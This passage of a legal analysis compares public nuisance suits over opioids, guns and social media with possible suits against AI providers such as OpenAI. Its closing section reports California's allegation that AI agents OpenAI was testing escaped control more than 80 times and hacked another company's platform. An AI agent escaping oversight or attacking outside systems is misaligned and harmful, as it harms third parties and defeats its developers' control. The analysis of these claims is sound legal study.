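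Two judges objected to parts of this reasoning. Killough agreed that the county's claim failed because the harm was individual and attenuated, but thought the majority went too far by ruling out a whole category of suits. Watts would have left the question of a public right to the legislature. Legislatures can create public nuisance claims. After a ship brought down Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge in 2024, Maryland passed a law making it a public nuisance for a carrier to damage public infrastructure so badly that it has to close.

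On 24 April 2026 the court vacated Baltimore's $152 million judgment and sent the case back to the trial court to apply the March ruling. Andre Davis, a former federal judge who was once the city's top lawyer, told The Daily Record (2026) that the court's recent decisions did not entirely end public nuisance claims in Maryland but would require "a very careful case-by-case analysis".

Under the Fourth Circuit's decision in Huntington, a breach of the federal rules would be evidence of a nuisance. The Maryland court instead treated the same kind of regulation as a reason for judges not to intervene, even if a company broke the rules. That approach depends on regulators doing their job, and Keenan observed that the DEA's resources are limited.

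### Which features carry over to a model provider

Like a drug distributor, the provider of a hosted model usually has a record of every transaction. In Huntington, Keenan faulted the trial judge for relying mainly on employees' descriptions of the monitoring systems and not addressing much of the documentary evidence. A government suing an AI provider could similarly compare the company's published safety policy with its records of how many conversations it flagged, how many its staff read, and how many it acted on.

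A low reporting rate would not prove much by itself. AmerisourceBergen reported 16 of the 775 orders that reached its limit, which looks bad because the limit was about three times a pharmacy's recent average and because the company was also helping customers avoid reports. If an AI provider's software flags every mention of a gun, reporting 2% of the flags to the police might be far too many.

Warning signs are also easier to define for pill orders than for AI misuse. A clerk can compare the size of an order with last month's or with the town's population. Most AI misuse depends on what the user says, and a novelist may send far more violent messages than someone planning a poisoning, who might ask only one polite question. The comparison with opioids works better for misuse that shows up as volume, such as an account that produces thousands of scam emails.

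Drug distributors and AI providers both face repeat suspicious customers. Distributors can deal with them more easily because each pharmacy has a registration and a known address, while a banned chatbot user can return with a new email address. The closest AI equivalent of a pharmacy is a company that pays to build its own service on the provider's model. The provider knows who that company is and can see unusual patterns in the company's traffic, even if it never deals with the people using the service.

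The Oklahoma Supreme Court's argument about control doesn't fit a hosted model, because the provider can refuse the next request, as a distributor can refuse the next order. It fits an open-weight developer at least as well as it fitted Johnson & Johnson. The objection about public rights applies to both kinds of model. The Restatement lists the right not to be "assaulted or defamed or defrauded" as an individual right, and that covers a good deal of AI misuse.

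The largest difference is the reporting duty. No general federal rule defines a suspicious user, requires an AI provider to report one, or forbids it to keep serving one. Without such a rule, a government would usually have to persuade a judge that the harm from the provider's conduct outweighed its usefulness. Faber applied that test to the distributors and ruled for them because he concluded that supplying medicine for legitimate needs could not be unreasonable. An AI provider would make the same argument about the millions of people who use its model harmlessly. However, the lack of regulation weakens one defence, because a provider can't easily argue to a Maryland judge that the problem should be left to an agency if no agency is responsible for it.

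### What the companies paid

Governments have won much more from opioid companies in settlements than in judgments that survived appeal.

| Case | Defendants | Result at trial | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma | One manufacturer | $465 million | State's highest court reversed it in 2021 |
| San Francisco | One pharmacy chain | Liable, amount undecided | $230 million settlement in 2023 |
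| Lake and Trumbull counties, Ohio | Three pharmacy chains | $650.9 million | State's highest court ruled out the claim in 2024 |
| Huntington and Cabell County | Three distributors | Companies won | Appeals court vacated the judgment in 2025 |
| Baltimore | Two distributors | $266 million, cut to $152 million | State's highest court vacated it in 2026 |

The largest deal is a national settlement worth $26 billion, which The Banner says resolved most of the claims against several of the biggest companies. The three large distributors account for up to $21 billion of this, and Carrier Management (2025) reports that they settled to end thousands of suits by state and local governments. Johnson & Johnson also joined the deal and went ahead with it even after winning in Oklahoma.

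One victory did not protect a company in the other 49 states, and a single loss could be very expensive. Huntington and Cabell County sought $2.5 billion, or nearly $17,000 per resident, while the distributors' national settlement comes to roughly $63 per American. A company facing thousands of such suits might sensibly pay to end them all, even if it expected to win most of them. The settlements also covered other claims, such as deceptive marketing, so the total doesn't measure the threat from nuisance claims alone.

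Communities that refused the national deal took a risk. Baltimore collected about $400 million from companies that settled before its trial. A lawyer who worked on other Maryland opioid suits told The Banner that this was nearly as much as the state will receive from the national settlement. Baltimore keeps that money, although Maryland's highest court has since rejected the legal theory the city used to win its verdict.

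## What the firearm cases decided

The Oklahoma Supreme Court's warning about nuisance suits against brewers and bars came from Chicago's case against the gun industry. Chicago was one of some thirty American cities and counties that sued the industry from 1998 onwards. They alleged that gun companies kept supplying shops that sold to criminals, and they wanted the industry to pay for the resulting policing and hospital care. Unlike opioid distributors, gun manufacturers had no federal duty to look for suspicious customers, so the plaintiffs mostly had to rely on general negligence and nuisance law.

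### Hamilton and the missing gun

A private suit had already tested the negligence theory. In January 1995 relatives of people killed with handguns sued 49 manufacturers in a federal court in New York, alleging, among other things, that negligent marketing fed the illegal trade. Hausman, in the trade magazine Small Arms Review, reports that the jury found 15 of 25 companies negligent. It awarded $3.95 million to Stephen Fox, who had survived a shooting, and $50,000 to his mother. Nobody had recovered the gun, so the court divided the damages by each company's share of the handgun market. Only three companies had to pay, and together they owed about an eighth of the award.

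In *Hamilton v. Beretta U.S.A. Corp.* (2001), New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, answered two questions from a federal appeals court. It held that the manufacturers did not owe these victims a duty of care in their marketing, and that market share was not a proper way to divide the damages. A handgun usually passed from its maker to a licensed distributor, then a licensed dealer, and then one or more buyers before reaching the shooter. The plaintiffs had not shown that more careful marketing would have kept a gun from any of the shooters. The court also refused to treat handguns like the pregnancy drug DES, because handguns are not interchangeable and the companies had not all marketed them in the same way.

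The court left open whether a manufacturer might owe a duty in a different case. In Williams v. Beemiller, a young man shot in Buffalo traced the gun through a trafficker to a particular dealer, distributor and manufacturer, and a New York appeals court let his negligence claim proceed. According to New York Appellate Digest's summary of the ruling, the Hamilton plaintiffs had lost because they could not connect specific manufacturers with the criminals.

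A claim by someone injured by the user of a hosted model is usually closer to Williams than to Hamilton, because the chat log identifies both the provider and the customer. Hamilton is a bigger obstacle to a claim that AI companies in general have made fraud or stalking more common.

### Three cities and the question of control

Chicago and Cook County sued 18 manufacturers, 4 distributors and 11 dealers in November 1998. The city and county relied heavily on federal traces of guns recovered by police, which showed that 1.2% of the country's dealers accounted for 57% of traced guns. They also described undercover police operations at the dealers' shops and alleged that the dealers sold guns even to buyers whose words or behaviour showed that they planned to break the law.

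In *City of Chicago v. Beretta U.S.A. Corp.* (2004), the Illinois Supreme Court ordered the dismissal of Chicago's public nuisance suit against gun companies. The court, in an opinion by Justice Garman, doubted that the public has a right to be free of the threat that others will misuse a lawful product, but did not decide the case on that ground. It held that the manufacturers and distributors owed the city no duty. It reasoned that changing how they did business would be an immense burden, and that the benefit was speculative if criminals could buy other companies' guns from other dealers.

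The claim against the dealers was stronger. Garman accepted that a jury might find their sales to be a cause in fact of the harm, but the claim failed on proximate cause. The alleged nuisance was the combined result of many crimes by people the dealers did not control, and in her view the dealers could not reasonably have foreseen it. She compared them with a car rental company whose car had passed through several hands before a drunk teenager crashed it. The ruling was unanimous, but five of the seven justices joined a separate opinion urging the legislature to act, according to JURIST's *Illinois Supreme Court dismisses gunmaker lawsuits* (2004).

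Ohio's highest court had allowed a similar suit two years earlier, by four votes to three (Federalist Society's *The Rise and Fall of Lead Paint Litigation in Ohio*). The manufacturers argued that they had no control over a gun by the time someone fired it. Sweeney replied in *City of Cincinnati v. Beretta U.S.A. Corporation* that the city instead alleged that the companies "control the creation and supply of this illegal, secondary market". On duty, he reasoned that the city did not need a special relationship with the manufacturers, because it was suing them for their own careless distribution and not for failing to restrain criminals.

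Gary, Indiana, made the most detailed allegations. In its undercover operations, one officer told a shop assistant that he could not lawfully buy a gun, for instance because of a felony conviction, and the assistant then sold one to a second officer, knowing it was for the first. Gary police recovered 2,136 handguns used in crimes between 1997 and 2000, and the dealers in the suit had sold 764 of them, more than a third. The city alleged that manufacturers knew which few dealers were making the illegal sales and could have changed their distribution to stop those sales.

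The Indiana Supreme Court let all of Gary's case proceed in 2003. In its opinion, reproduced as FindLaw's *City of Gary v. Smith & Wesson Corp*, the court held that a lawful business can be a nuisance if it foreseeably imposes costs on other people that the business ought to bear. It suggested that manufacturers could at least stop supplying the few dealers known for illegal sales. It warned that the city might face "insurmountable" obstacles in proving its damages, but Indiana law allowed the city to seek an injunction even if it could not prove them.

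None of the three courts rejected the claims solely because the defendants no longer controlled the guns. Garman said control was relevant to proximate cause and to the design of an injunction, and noted that dealers could obey an order limiting future sales without controlling guns they had already sold. The courts disagreed mainly about how far responsibility should extend through a chain of other people's crimes. Procedure may have contributed to the disagreement, since Illinois requires plaintiffs to allege more facts in their complaints than Ohio does.

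Among AI providers, Gary's theory best fits those that sell access through resellers, because they can cut off a reseller whose customers keep committing fraud.

The cities whose suits survived motions to dismiss gained little. Cincinnati dropped its case in 2003 without a trial. Ohio's legislature then amended the state's product liability statute, partly in response to the Cincinnati ruling, according to Court News Ohio. Those amendments later defeated the claims of Ohio counties that sued pharmacies over opioids.

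### The federal shield of 2005

Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act in 2005. It bars civil suits against makers and sellers of guns and ammunition over harm "resulting from the criminal or unlawful misuse" of their products. The bar covers injunctions and abatement as well as damages, in state and federal courts, and Congress required courts to dismiss pending suits. One of Congress's stated reasons was that a "maverick judicial officer or petit jury" might otherwise impose liability that no legislature had approved.

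The Act has several exceptions, including some for defective products and broken contracts. Two are especially relevant to misuse:

- *Negligent entrustment.* A victim can still sue a seller on this ground, so a case like Kitchen v. K-Mart, about the rifle sold to a drunk man, could go ahead.
- *Knowing violation of a sales law.* A victim can sue a maker or seller that knowingly violated a state or federal statute "applicable to the sale or marketing" of guns, if the violation was a proximate cause of the harm. Lawyers call this the predicate exception, because the suit depends on an underlying, or predicate, violation.

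Congress's examples of such violations include falsifying sales records and helping to sell a gun to someone barred from owning one. Courts have disagreed about whether more general statutes also count. In 2007, an Indiana appeals court agreed with the city of Gary that the state's general nuisance statute did (The Indiana Lawyer's *Court rules on gun manufacturer suit*). According to the law firm Foley, the judges relied on the fact that Indiana's supreme court had already applied the statute to the same defendants. In 2008, a federal appeals court held that the Act barred a suit New York City had brought against the industry in 2000 under the state's criminal nuisance law, which applies to everyone.

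Soto v. Bushmaster (2019) took the exception further. In 2012, a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut, using a rifle his mother had bought lawfully. Families of nine of the dead and a survivor sued the manufacturer. The Connecticut Supreme Court dismissed their negligent entrustment claim because the companies in the chain of sale had no reason to distrust the mother. But it voted four to three to allow a claim under the state's unfair trade practices law, which applies to all businesses. The families alleged that the company had illegally advertised the rifle for military-style attacks on people. The manufacturer's insurers settled for $73 million in 2022, so no jury decided whether the advertising had influenced the gunman.

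### New York's statute

New York's courts had been unwilling to hold the gun industry liable without legislation. In 2003, an appeals court dismissed the state's public nuisance suit against gun makers, partly because it thought the legislature and the executive were better placed to deal with the problem (Casemine reproduces the opinion). In 2021, the legislature passed a nuisance statute specifically for the gun industry, so that violating it would satisfy the predicate exception.

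The statute has two main rules. Gun companies must not "knowingly or recklessly" contribute to a condition that endangers public health or safety in New York, through unlawful or unreasonable conduct. They must also use "reasonable controls and procedures" to prevent their products from being sold or used unlawfully in the state. The statute's examples include security against theft and screening out traffickers, straw purchasers (people who buy a gun for somebody else) and buyers at risk of hurting themselves or others. The attorney general, city lawyers and anyone harmed by a violation can sue, according to the state's brief to the US Supreme Court (James, Underwood and colleagues, *Brief in Opposition*, 2026).

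The National Shooting Sports Foundation, a trade association, and 14 of its members challenged the statute before anyone had enforced it against them. They argued that only laws with concrete obligations, like the record-keeping rules Congress had listed, could satisfy the exception. Otherwise, they said, a state could revive the barred nuisance suits just by naming the gun industry in a general law.

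The Second Circuit upheld the statute in *National Shooting Sports Foundation, Inc. v. James* (2025). The court held that Congress's examples were illustrations and that a law expressly regulating firearms was enough. Because the companies had challenged the whole statute in advance, they had to show that it could never be applied lawfully. The court said the statute could lawfully apply, for example, to a manufacturer that knowingly skips background checks and illegally sells a gun to someone who then commits a shooting.

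Judge Dennis Jacobs agreed with the result but thought New York was evading the Act. When Congress closes a door, he wrote, it does not intend for states to "jimmy a window". New York's statute covers recklessness, while the federal exception requires a knowing violation, so he expected judges to dismiss suits in which plaintiffs prove only recklessness, unless the two standards turn out to be equivalent. He would also have required a sales law to be clear enough to "allow compliance with confidence".

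The appeals court declined to rehear the case, and on 15 June 2026 the US Supreme Court refused to take it. New York counts at least nine states with laws written to satisfy the exception, according to Stempel (2026), *US Supreme Court rebuffs challenge to New York law*. The refusal was not a ruling on the merits, and suits over how these laws apply to particular companies are still in the lower courts.

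After the refusal, the trade association's spokesman compared the law to making Anheuser-Busch and Ford pay for drunk driving. His comparison omits the bar that served the driver, but New York's law applies to dealers as well as manufacturers, and a dealer who sells to an obvious straw purchaser is in much the same position as a bartender who serves an obviously drunk customer.

### When helping a customer counts as taking part

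Mexico's government made a different argument under the predicate exception. Aiding and abetting an illegal gun sale violates a federal sales law, so a company that knowingly helped dealers sell to traffickers would lose its protection. Mexico alleged that American manufacturers knew some dealers were supplying the drug cartels and kept selling to those dealers through distributors.

In Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos (2025), the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the gun companies. Mexico had not identified any specific illegal sale they had helped with. Justice Elena Kagan's opinion treated the manufacturers' failure to police dealers as indifference at most, not assistance. Making military-style rifles and guns with Spanish-language names did not show an intent to help cartels either, since many law-abiding people buy them.

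The Court relied on Twitter v. Taamneh, a case about Islamic State's use of online platforms. Under the test in Taamneh, a defendant must consciously and culpably take part in the wrong so as to help it succeed. The social media companies' recommendation software treated Islamic State's videos like any others, and failing to remove a bad user is usually not participation. The Court left room for liability if a company serves a dangerous customer in an unusual way. Its example was a 1943 case in which a mail-order drug company sold a doctor far more morphine than a normal practice could use.

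In the copyright case Cox v. Sony, music companies had sent the internet provider Cox more than 163,000 notices over about two years about subscribers who were illegally sharing songs. Cox cut off 32 subscribers for illegal sharing, and a jury awarded the music companies $1 billion. In 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Cox, holding that a company that serves the general public is not liable for its customers' infringement merely because it knows some of them will infringe. The company must intend its service to be used for infringement, and a plaintiff can prove that intent by showing that the company encouraged infringement or designed the service for it.

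Cox is the closest of the three to a flagged ChatGPT account because the notices pointed to particular subscribers, but continuing to serve them was not enough for liability. A plaintiff who accused an AI provider of aiding and abetting an attack would have one better argument, because a chatbot that drafts a plan does more than carry someone else's data. However, these tests depend on what the company knew and intended, and perhaps nobody there knew about the reply when the model wrote it.

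Taamneh and the other two rulings don't decide ordinary negligence claims, which state law governs. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs could therefore lose a claim that OpenAI aided the shooter and still win a claim that it carelessly ignored a warning, if a court finds that OpenAI owed them a duty of care. Providers will cite the rulings anyway, because judges who are reluctant to hold a business responsible for its customers' crimes may find the reasoning persuasive on duty as well.

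### Closing and reopening liability by statute

The gun industry obtained federal protection from lawsuits in the 2005 Act, before any city had won a lasting judgment. A legislature can also end a suit that has already survived in court. Gary's case survived the 2005 Act, but Indiana later passed a law allowing only the state to sue gun companies. The Indiana Court of Appeals upheld that law and ordered the case dismissed after 26 years, according to an industry press release, *NSSF Praises Indiana Court Decision to End City of Gary Lawsuit* (The Shooting Wire, 2026).

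Plaintiffs suing AI companies could lose their claims in the same way if Congress adopted one of the proposals to shield the industry, depending on the law's exceptions. An AI law modelled on the 2005 Act would block most claims that a model's general safeguards were too weak, but a claim about a user the provider had already flagged might survive as negligent entrustment if giving someone access to software counted as supplying a product. The 2005 Act applies only to American courts, so a similar AI law would leave the Tumbler Ridge families free to sue in British Columbia, where OpenAI says their cases belong.

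New York's experience shows that a state can restore some liability by telling sellers which precautions to take. AI providers have no federal shield like the one protecting gun sellers, so a state doesn't need to fit its law into an exception. A statute requiring safeguards would still help victims, because judges who will not create a duty for a whole industry, as in Hamilton and Chicago, may enforce one that a legislature has written. California's and New York's laws on safety frameworks are a poor substitute because they mainly address catastrophic risks.

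A legislature could also write a more precise law than New York did for guns. For example, it could require staff to review a flagged threat of violence within a day. Providers would then know what compliance requires, and victims would have something definite to prove. This would address much of Jacobs's objection to vague duties, but it would not help the victim of a user whose messages the software never flagged.

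## Public nuisance claims against AI providers

No state appears to have passed a nuisance statute for AI companies like New York's for gun companies, so a government that sues an AI provider for public nuisance has to rely on the general doctrine. The closest precedents are suits against social media companies, and one state has won such a case at trial.

### The social media cases

Hundreds of school districts have sued Meta, TikTok, Snap and Google, arguing that students' compulsive use of their apps disrupts classrooms and forces schools to spend more on counselling. In June 2024 Carolyn Kuhl, a state judge in Los Angeles, rejected the districts' claims. But that autumn Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge in Oakland, let most of their negligence and nuisance claims proceed.

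New Mexico's attorney general took a nuisance claim against Meta to trial in 2026. A jury first found, on a separate claim, that Meta had misled young people about the risks of its platforms. It counted 75,000 violations of the state's consumer-protection statute and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 each, or $375 million. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard the nuisance claim without a jury and ruled for the state on 6 August in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026).

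Meta had compared itself to a factory that pollutes the air, to argue that a judge may make the owner stop the emissions but may not close the factory. Biedscheid adopted the comparison and treated psychological harm to children and their sexual exploitation as the pollution. In his view, the harm interfered with a public right because it spread beyond the platforms to schools, hospitals and the police. He cited an example from the Restatement, in which polluting a stream is not a public nuisance merely because it deprives fifty or a hundred landowners of water, but is one if it closes a public beach or kills the fish that everyone is entitled to catch.

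He also held that a public nuisance in New Mexico need not involve land, relying on a 1940 case in which the state's supreme court allowed an injunction against a man who practised medicine without the necessary skill. The court had reasoned that someone who treats "all manner of ills" day after day endangers the whole community. Anyone suing over a chatbot's medical advice will probably cite that case.

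One expert testified that a tenth of New Mexico's children aged 11 to 17 have a mental health problem they would not have had without social media. That figure covers every platform, and American teenagers use YouTube and TikTok more than Instagram. Following California's lead paint decision, Biedscheid held that Meta only had to be a substantial factor in causing the harm, even if other companies also contributed. He reduced the amount Meta had to pay to reflect its market share.

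The part of the case closest to AI misuse concerned adults who used Instagram to find and exploit children. Meta's tests in 2019 had found that teenagers made up 26% of the people it recommended to "groomers". In 2020 an employee wrote that the "People You May Know" feature was responsible for 80% of the improper connections between adults and minors. Biedscheid could therefore hold Meta responsible for introducing the adults to the minors, as well as for failing to stop a criminal. He compared Meta to a physical business whose operation leads to repeated breaches of the law, essentially the theory cities use against liquor stores and motels.

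His order also covers Meta's AI chatbots. Meta had said it was surprised that people were not using them as instructed, and the judge answered that malicious and mischievous use was "reasonably expected". He ordered Meta to prevent romantic or sexual exchanges between its chatbots and New Mexico users under 18, and to stop adults from using the chatbots to simulate such exchanges with a minor. A court has therefore already used nuisance law to make an AI provider prevent a form of misuse. But the precedent is limited, because the chatbots were a small part of a case about social media and the judge wrote only a few paragraphs of findings on them.

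Meta must pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment. The state had wanted 15 years of programmes, but Biedscheid allowed five because he thought a longer plan would pay for harms that do not yet exist. He also refused to limit autoplay and endless scrolling or to change Meta's recommendation algorithms, partly because of the company's speech-law protections. Meta's competitors were also not in court, and restricting Meta alone could have driven its users to them.

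Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, calls the liability theory the first of its kind. Meta said it would appeal, according to Fox Business' *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections*. A trial court's ruling also does not bind judges elsewhere.

### What the Meta settlement resolved

Less than three weeks later, Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, subject to court approval (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026). The trial had begun on 18 August, and the states were seeking about $200 billion (Associated Press, *Meta Reaches $17B Settlement With States Over Teen Social Media Addiction*, 2026).

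The settlement is weak evidence for the nuisance theory. California's suit, for example, relied on a federal children's privacy statute and state laws against false advertising and unfair competition. Florida, New Mexico and Texas are not among the participating states. Individuals and school districts can continue their own suits (Ortutay and Chan, 2026).

One settlement term addresses Biedscheid's concern that restricting one company would send its users to a rival. Meta will limit users under 18 to two hours a day unless a parent lifts the limit, and the limit will drop to one hour if other social media companies agree to similar terms. A court that orders one AI company to adopt a strict safeguard would face the same risk. A settlement can make an obligation depend on what competitors do more easily than a judge can.

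### Which governments plead nuisance against AI companies

Most of the states suing OpenAI, including Oregon and the eight that sued in October, have relied on consumer-protection law. Florida and California have also pleaded nuisance.

Consumer-protection law appeals to states because it targets misleading or unfair treatment of customers, so they don't have to prove interference with a public right or trace an injury through someone else's crime. Penalties also add up with each violation, as they did against Meta. But the law offers little to the victim of a user's attack, who usually never saw the company's advertising and was not its customer, so nuisance law is a better fit for a state that wants to protect such people.

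The table compares New Mexico's case with the two nuisance suits against OpenAI. Everything in the OpenAI columns is an allegation.

| | New Mexico v. Meta | Florida v. OpenAI | California v. OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | Nuisance and consumer protection | Nuisance, negligence, product liability, fraud and consumer protection | Nuisance and unfair competition |
| Harm | Poor mental health and sexual exploitation among children | Shootings, suicides, teenagers' dependence on ChatGPT and weaker critical thinking | Attacks on outside computer systems during OpenAI's own tests |
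| Who did the immediate harm | Predators, and the platforms' design | Violent users, and ChatGPT itself | OpenAI's AI agents |
| Knowledge | Internal research on addictive features and on predators | A 2023 statement that the model might advise on crimes, and staff requests for more testing | Years of warnings about AI cyberattacks, and missed signs that agents had escaped |
| Remedy | $567 million fund and changes to the apps, plus $375 million in penalties | Damages, penalties, and money and orders to end the nuisance | Abatement, injunction and penalties |

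British Columbia sued in September to recover what the Tumbler Ridge shooting cost the public, so the main difficulty in its case is whether a government can claim that money at all.

### Florida's nuisance count

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in Highlands County on 1 June 2026. The nuisance claim is the last of ten counts in his *Complaint* (2026). It defines a public nuisance as "any annoyance to the community or harm to public health" and relies mostly on the conduct described in the other nine counts.

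OpenAI moved the case to federal court, where it came before Judge Aileen Cannon (Breckenridge 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*). The state, which had expressly disclaimed any federal claim, asked for the case to go back. In September a federal judge returned it to state court (Dickerson 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). That ruling decided only where the case would be heard. As of early December, no court appears to have decided whether ChatGPT can be a public nuisance.

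Florida relies on both statute and common law, but the statute may not cover chatbots. Section 60.05 lets the attorney general sue to end nuisances as defined in another section, which mainly describes places, such as a "building, booth, tent, or place" that injures the community's health. The legislature was thinking of brothels and drug houses. Because a chatbot is not a place, the state may have to depend on the common law, where nuisance is defined more loosely but judges have more reason to be cautious.

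Florida says ChatGPT has harmed public health, safety and peace throughout the state. Its evidence of violence there is mainly the Florida State University shooting and the killing of two graduate students at the University of South Florida. Most of its other examples of violence come from elsewhere, including Maine, Nevada and British Columbia. A judge could see these crimes as a small number of private injuries with a common cause rather than interference with a public right. In New Mexico, by contrast, one expert estimated that more than 70,000 children had suffered sexual abuse involving technology in a single year, and the state had data on emergency rooms, schools and police workloads.

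Florida's stronger evidence of widespread harm is about harm to users themselves. It alleges that tens of thousands of children under 13 in the state use ChatGPT, and cites research on teenagers' dependence on chatbots and on the effects of heavy AI use on thinking skills. These allegations look more like New Mexico's case, but they have little to do with misuse, because the person harmed is the customer and nobody intends the harm. Florida could win its nuisance count on this evidence without the court deciding anything about a provider's responsibility for violent users.

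*Control.* OpenAI can't easily argue, as the opioid maker did in Oklahoma, that it no longer controls what it supplied, but it can argue that it doesn't control what a user does after closing the app. Florida will answer, as New Mexico did against Meta, that its claim concerns the company's own contribution to the harm. That contribution is easier to identify in Meta's case because Instagram recommended children to predators, whereas in many of the conversations Florida describes, ChatGPT answered a question the user had asked.

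*Knowledge.* OpenAI wrote in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that the model might produce undesirable content, "such as giving advice on committing crimes". Florida also alleges that the company tested a later model, GPT-4o, for one week when it needed months, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. If true, these allegations would show that OpenAI knew of a general danger. California's lead paint decision required more than that. The companies had to have promoted the paint for the very use they knew was hazardous.

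Under that test, Florida's allegations about teenagers are much stronger than its allegations about violence. The state quotes OpenAI telling parents that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default", and claims the company knew it was unsafe for them. Nobody alleges that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT for planning an attack. Florida courts don't have to follow California's test, and the state pleads only that OpenAI knew or should have known its design would create a nuisance. But a judge who wants to limit nuisance law might well adopt California's stricter test.

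### What a Florida judge could order

On 28 September, Florida asked for a temporary injunction, a court order that would apply while the case continues. The order would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and keep minors off ChatGPT, as Stan (2026) reported in *Stop calling it safe*. The request is part of the June case, according to the News Service of Florida's Rohrer (2026) in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*.

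The part about new models is hard to justify as abatement. The harm alleged in June came from models OpenAI had already released, and the state does not allege that any model still in development has hurt anyone in Florida. A ban on development would also affect OpenAI's users in every other state. Biedscheid limited his order to New Mexico accounts and refused requests that he found vague or that would have effectively put the court in charge of the defendant's operations. He also declined to appoint a monitor who would have decided both what to measure and what level was acceptable. "Independent safeguards" would raise similar objections unless Florida specified which tests a model had to pass and who would run them.

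Keeping minors off ChatGPT would be a more definite remedy and closer to the harm, but still a blunt one, because many teenagers use the service for schoolwork. OpenAI would also need a way to establish users' ages. Biedscheid found that federal limits on collecting children's data prevented him from ordering strict age checks, and he left the wider problem to legislators.

He did order several measures that a judge could adapt for a hosted model:

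- *A deadline for human review.* A person must read every report of child sexual exploitation from a New Mexico user within 48 hours.
- *A ban that follows the person.* Meta must disable all of an adult offender's accounts after one proven case of exploitation, and use its most advanced matching tools to keep that person from opening new ones.
- *Better reports to the authorities.* A person must check new child abuse material before Meta refers it. Police had testified that most of Meta's reports were "junk tips", and that about 75% required a warrant because no human at the company had looked at the contents.

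The last measure points to a risk in having AI companies send more conversations to the police. An order that rewarded a high number of reports could leave investigators with less time for the serious ones. A judge could instead require a company to have trained staff read each flagged threat within a set time, and then check whether it did.

OpenAI may also argue that there is nothing left to abate, since a court will order an end to a nuisance only if it is continuing or likely to recur. Florida blames GPT-4o for several of its most serious examples, including the conversations with the Tumbler Ridge shooter, and acknowledges that OpenAI has since released the GPT-5 family. Meta had also improved its protections during litigation, and Biedscheid responded by ordering it to keep them for five years. Florida could ask for a similar order, but it would need some evidence that the newer models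 have similar faults.

### Recovering what the state has spent

Florida says the nuisance has imposed severe economic costs on the state, and it wants money as well as an injunction. American courts have often refused to let governments recover the ordinary cost of emergency services from the person who made them necessary. In City of Flagstaff v. Atchison, Topeka & Santa Fe Railway (1983), a federal appeals court rejected an Arizona city's claim for the cost of an evacuation after railway tank cars derailed. The court reasoned that taxpayers normally bear such costs and that a legislature could change the rule.

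Courts divided over this rule in the gun cases. The Illinois Supreme Court applied it against Chicago, while Ohio's and Indiana's highest courts held that it did not automatically defeat the claims of Cincinnati and Gary. Those two courts reasoned, roughly, that a continuing course of misconduct differs from a single accident. Florida could make the same argument against OpenAI, although a few separate crimes are a less convincing example of a continuing burden than years of illegal gun sales.

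Governments can get money for future programmes more easily than reimbursement for past spending. New Mexico's nuisance statute provides for abatement and does not mention damages, but Biedscheid still ordered Meta to fund treatment, reasoning that paying for abatement in advance is a way of carrying it out. He relied partly on the California lead paint case, where the court allowed a fund for future work but did not reimburse what governments had already spent. Florida would therefore do better to ask for, say, a mental health programme for young users than for the police costs of the university shooting.

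British Columbia has the opposite problem, since most of its Tumbler Ridge spending went to a single event that is over. Under the American rule it might recover very little. But the province's Health Care Costs Recovery Act lets the government claim the cost of treating an injured person from whoever wrongfully caused the injury. The Act covers medical care but not policing, and the province would still have to prove that OpenAI was at fault. If OpenAI succeeds in moving the Tumbler Ridge cases to British Columbia, the judges there would be familiar with the Act.

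### How OpenAI is likely to answer

OpenAI's known arguments about liability come mostly from the private suits over the university shooting. In those suits, it denies liability for a criminal's use of factual information and, Law360 reported, argues that ChatGPT is not a product. The early dispute in the state's own case was over who would hear it, and Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* describes OpenAI as fighting to keep the suit away from a state jury.

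The argument about factual information is stronger against a nuisance claim than against some of the private claims. If the state objects to ChatGPT giving out facts found in any library, it will struggle to describe an order that stops this without making the service much less useful.

Arguing that ChatGPT is not a product would help OpenAI against Florida's strict liability claims, which require it to be one. But it would weaken the objection that nuisance suits evade products liability law, since a service that OpenAI runs every day looks more like a business its owner could manage differently. Florida has the opposite problem, because it pleads both that ChatGPT is a product and that distributing it is a nuisance. Plaintiffs may plead alternative theories, so Florida need not choose yet.

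OpenAI can also cite Penelas v. Arms Technology (2001), Miami-Dade County's suit against gun makers. A Florida appeals court upheld the suit's dismissal and called the injunction the county wanted an attempt to regulate firearms "through the medium of the judiciary". Florida trial judges generally must follow an appeals court from another part of the state if their own has not ruled on the point. Uthmeier can distinguish the case by arguing that Florida's attorney general has statewide authority that a county lacks, and that OpenAI still operates the product he wants to change. But his request to control how the company develops models is open to the same criticism as the county's.

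### California's suit over OpenAI's own agents

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. Like the advocacy groups' suit, his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns the alleged July attack in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked another company's platform. Bonta says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

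This suit avoids most of the difficulties that arise when a user misuses a model, because OpenAI ran the tests on systems it controlled and cannot call anyone else's act a superseding cause. According to Bonta, the company deliberately left out safeguards that it puts in its public models, and had ignored or missed signs of escape in the preceding weeks.

The public right is the element most open to dispute, because hacking one company's computers is ordinarily a private wrong against that company. Bonta argues that the danger extends to anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet, and that the public should not have to pay to protect itself against a company's experiments. This approach has old support in English and American courts, which have sometimes treated the careless storage of gunpowder near houses as a public nuisance before anything exploded, because the neighbours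 all lived with the risk. The comparison is stronger if escapes are frequent, so the figure of 80 matters. It would be weaker if most of those incidents were trivial, and Bonta complains that OpenAI has refused to provide the details that would settle this.

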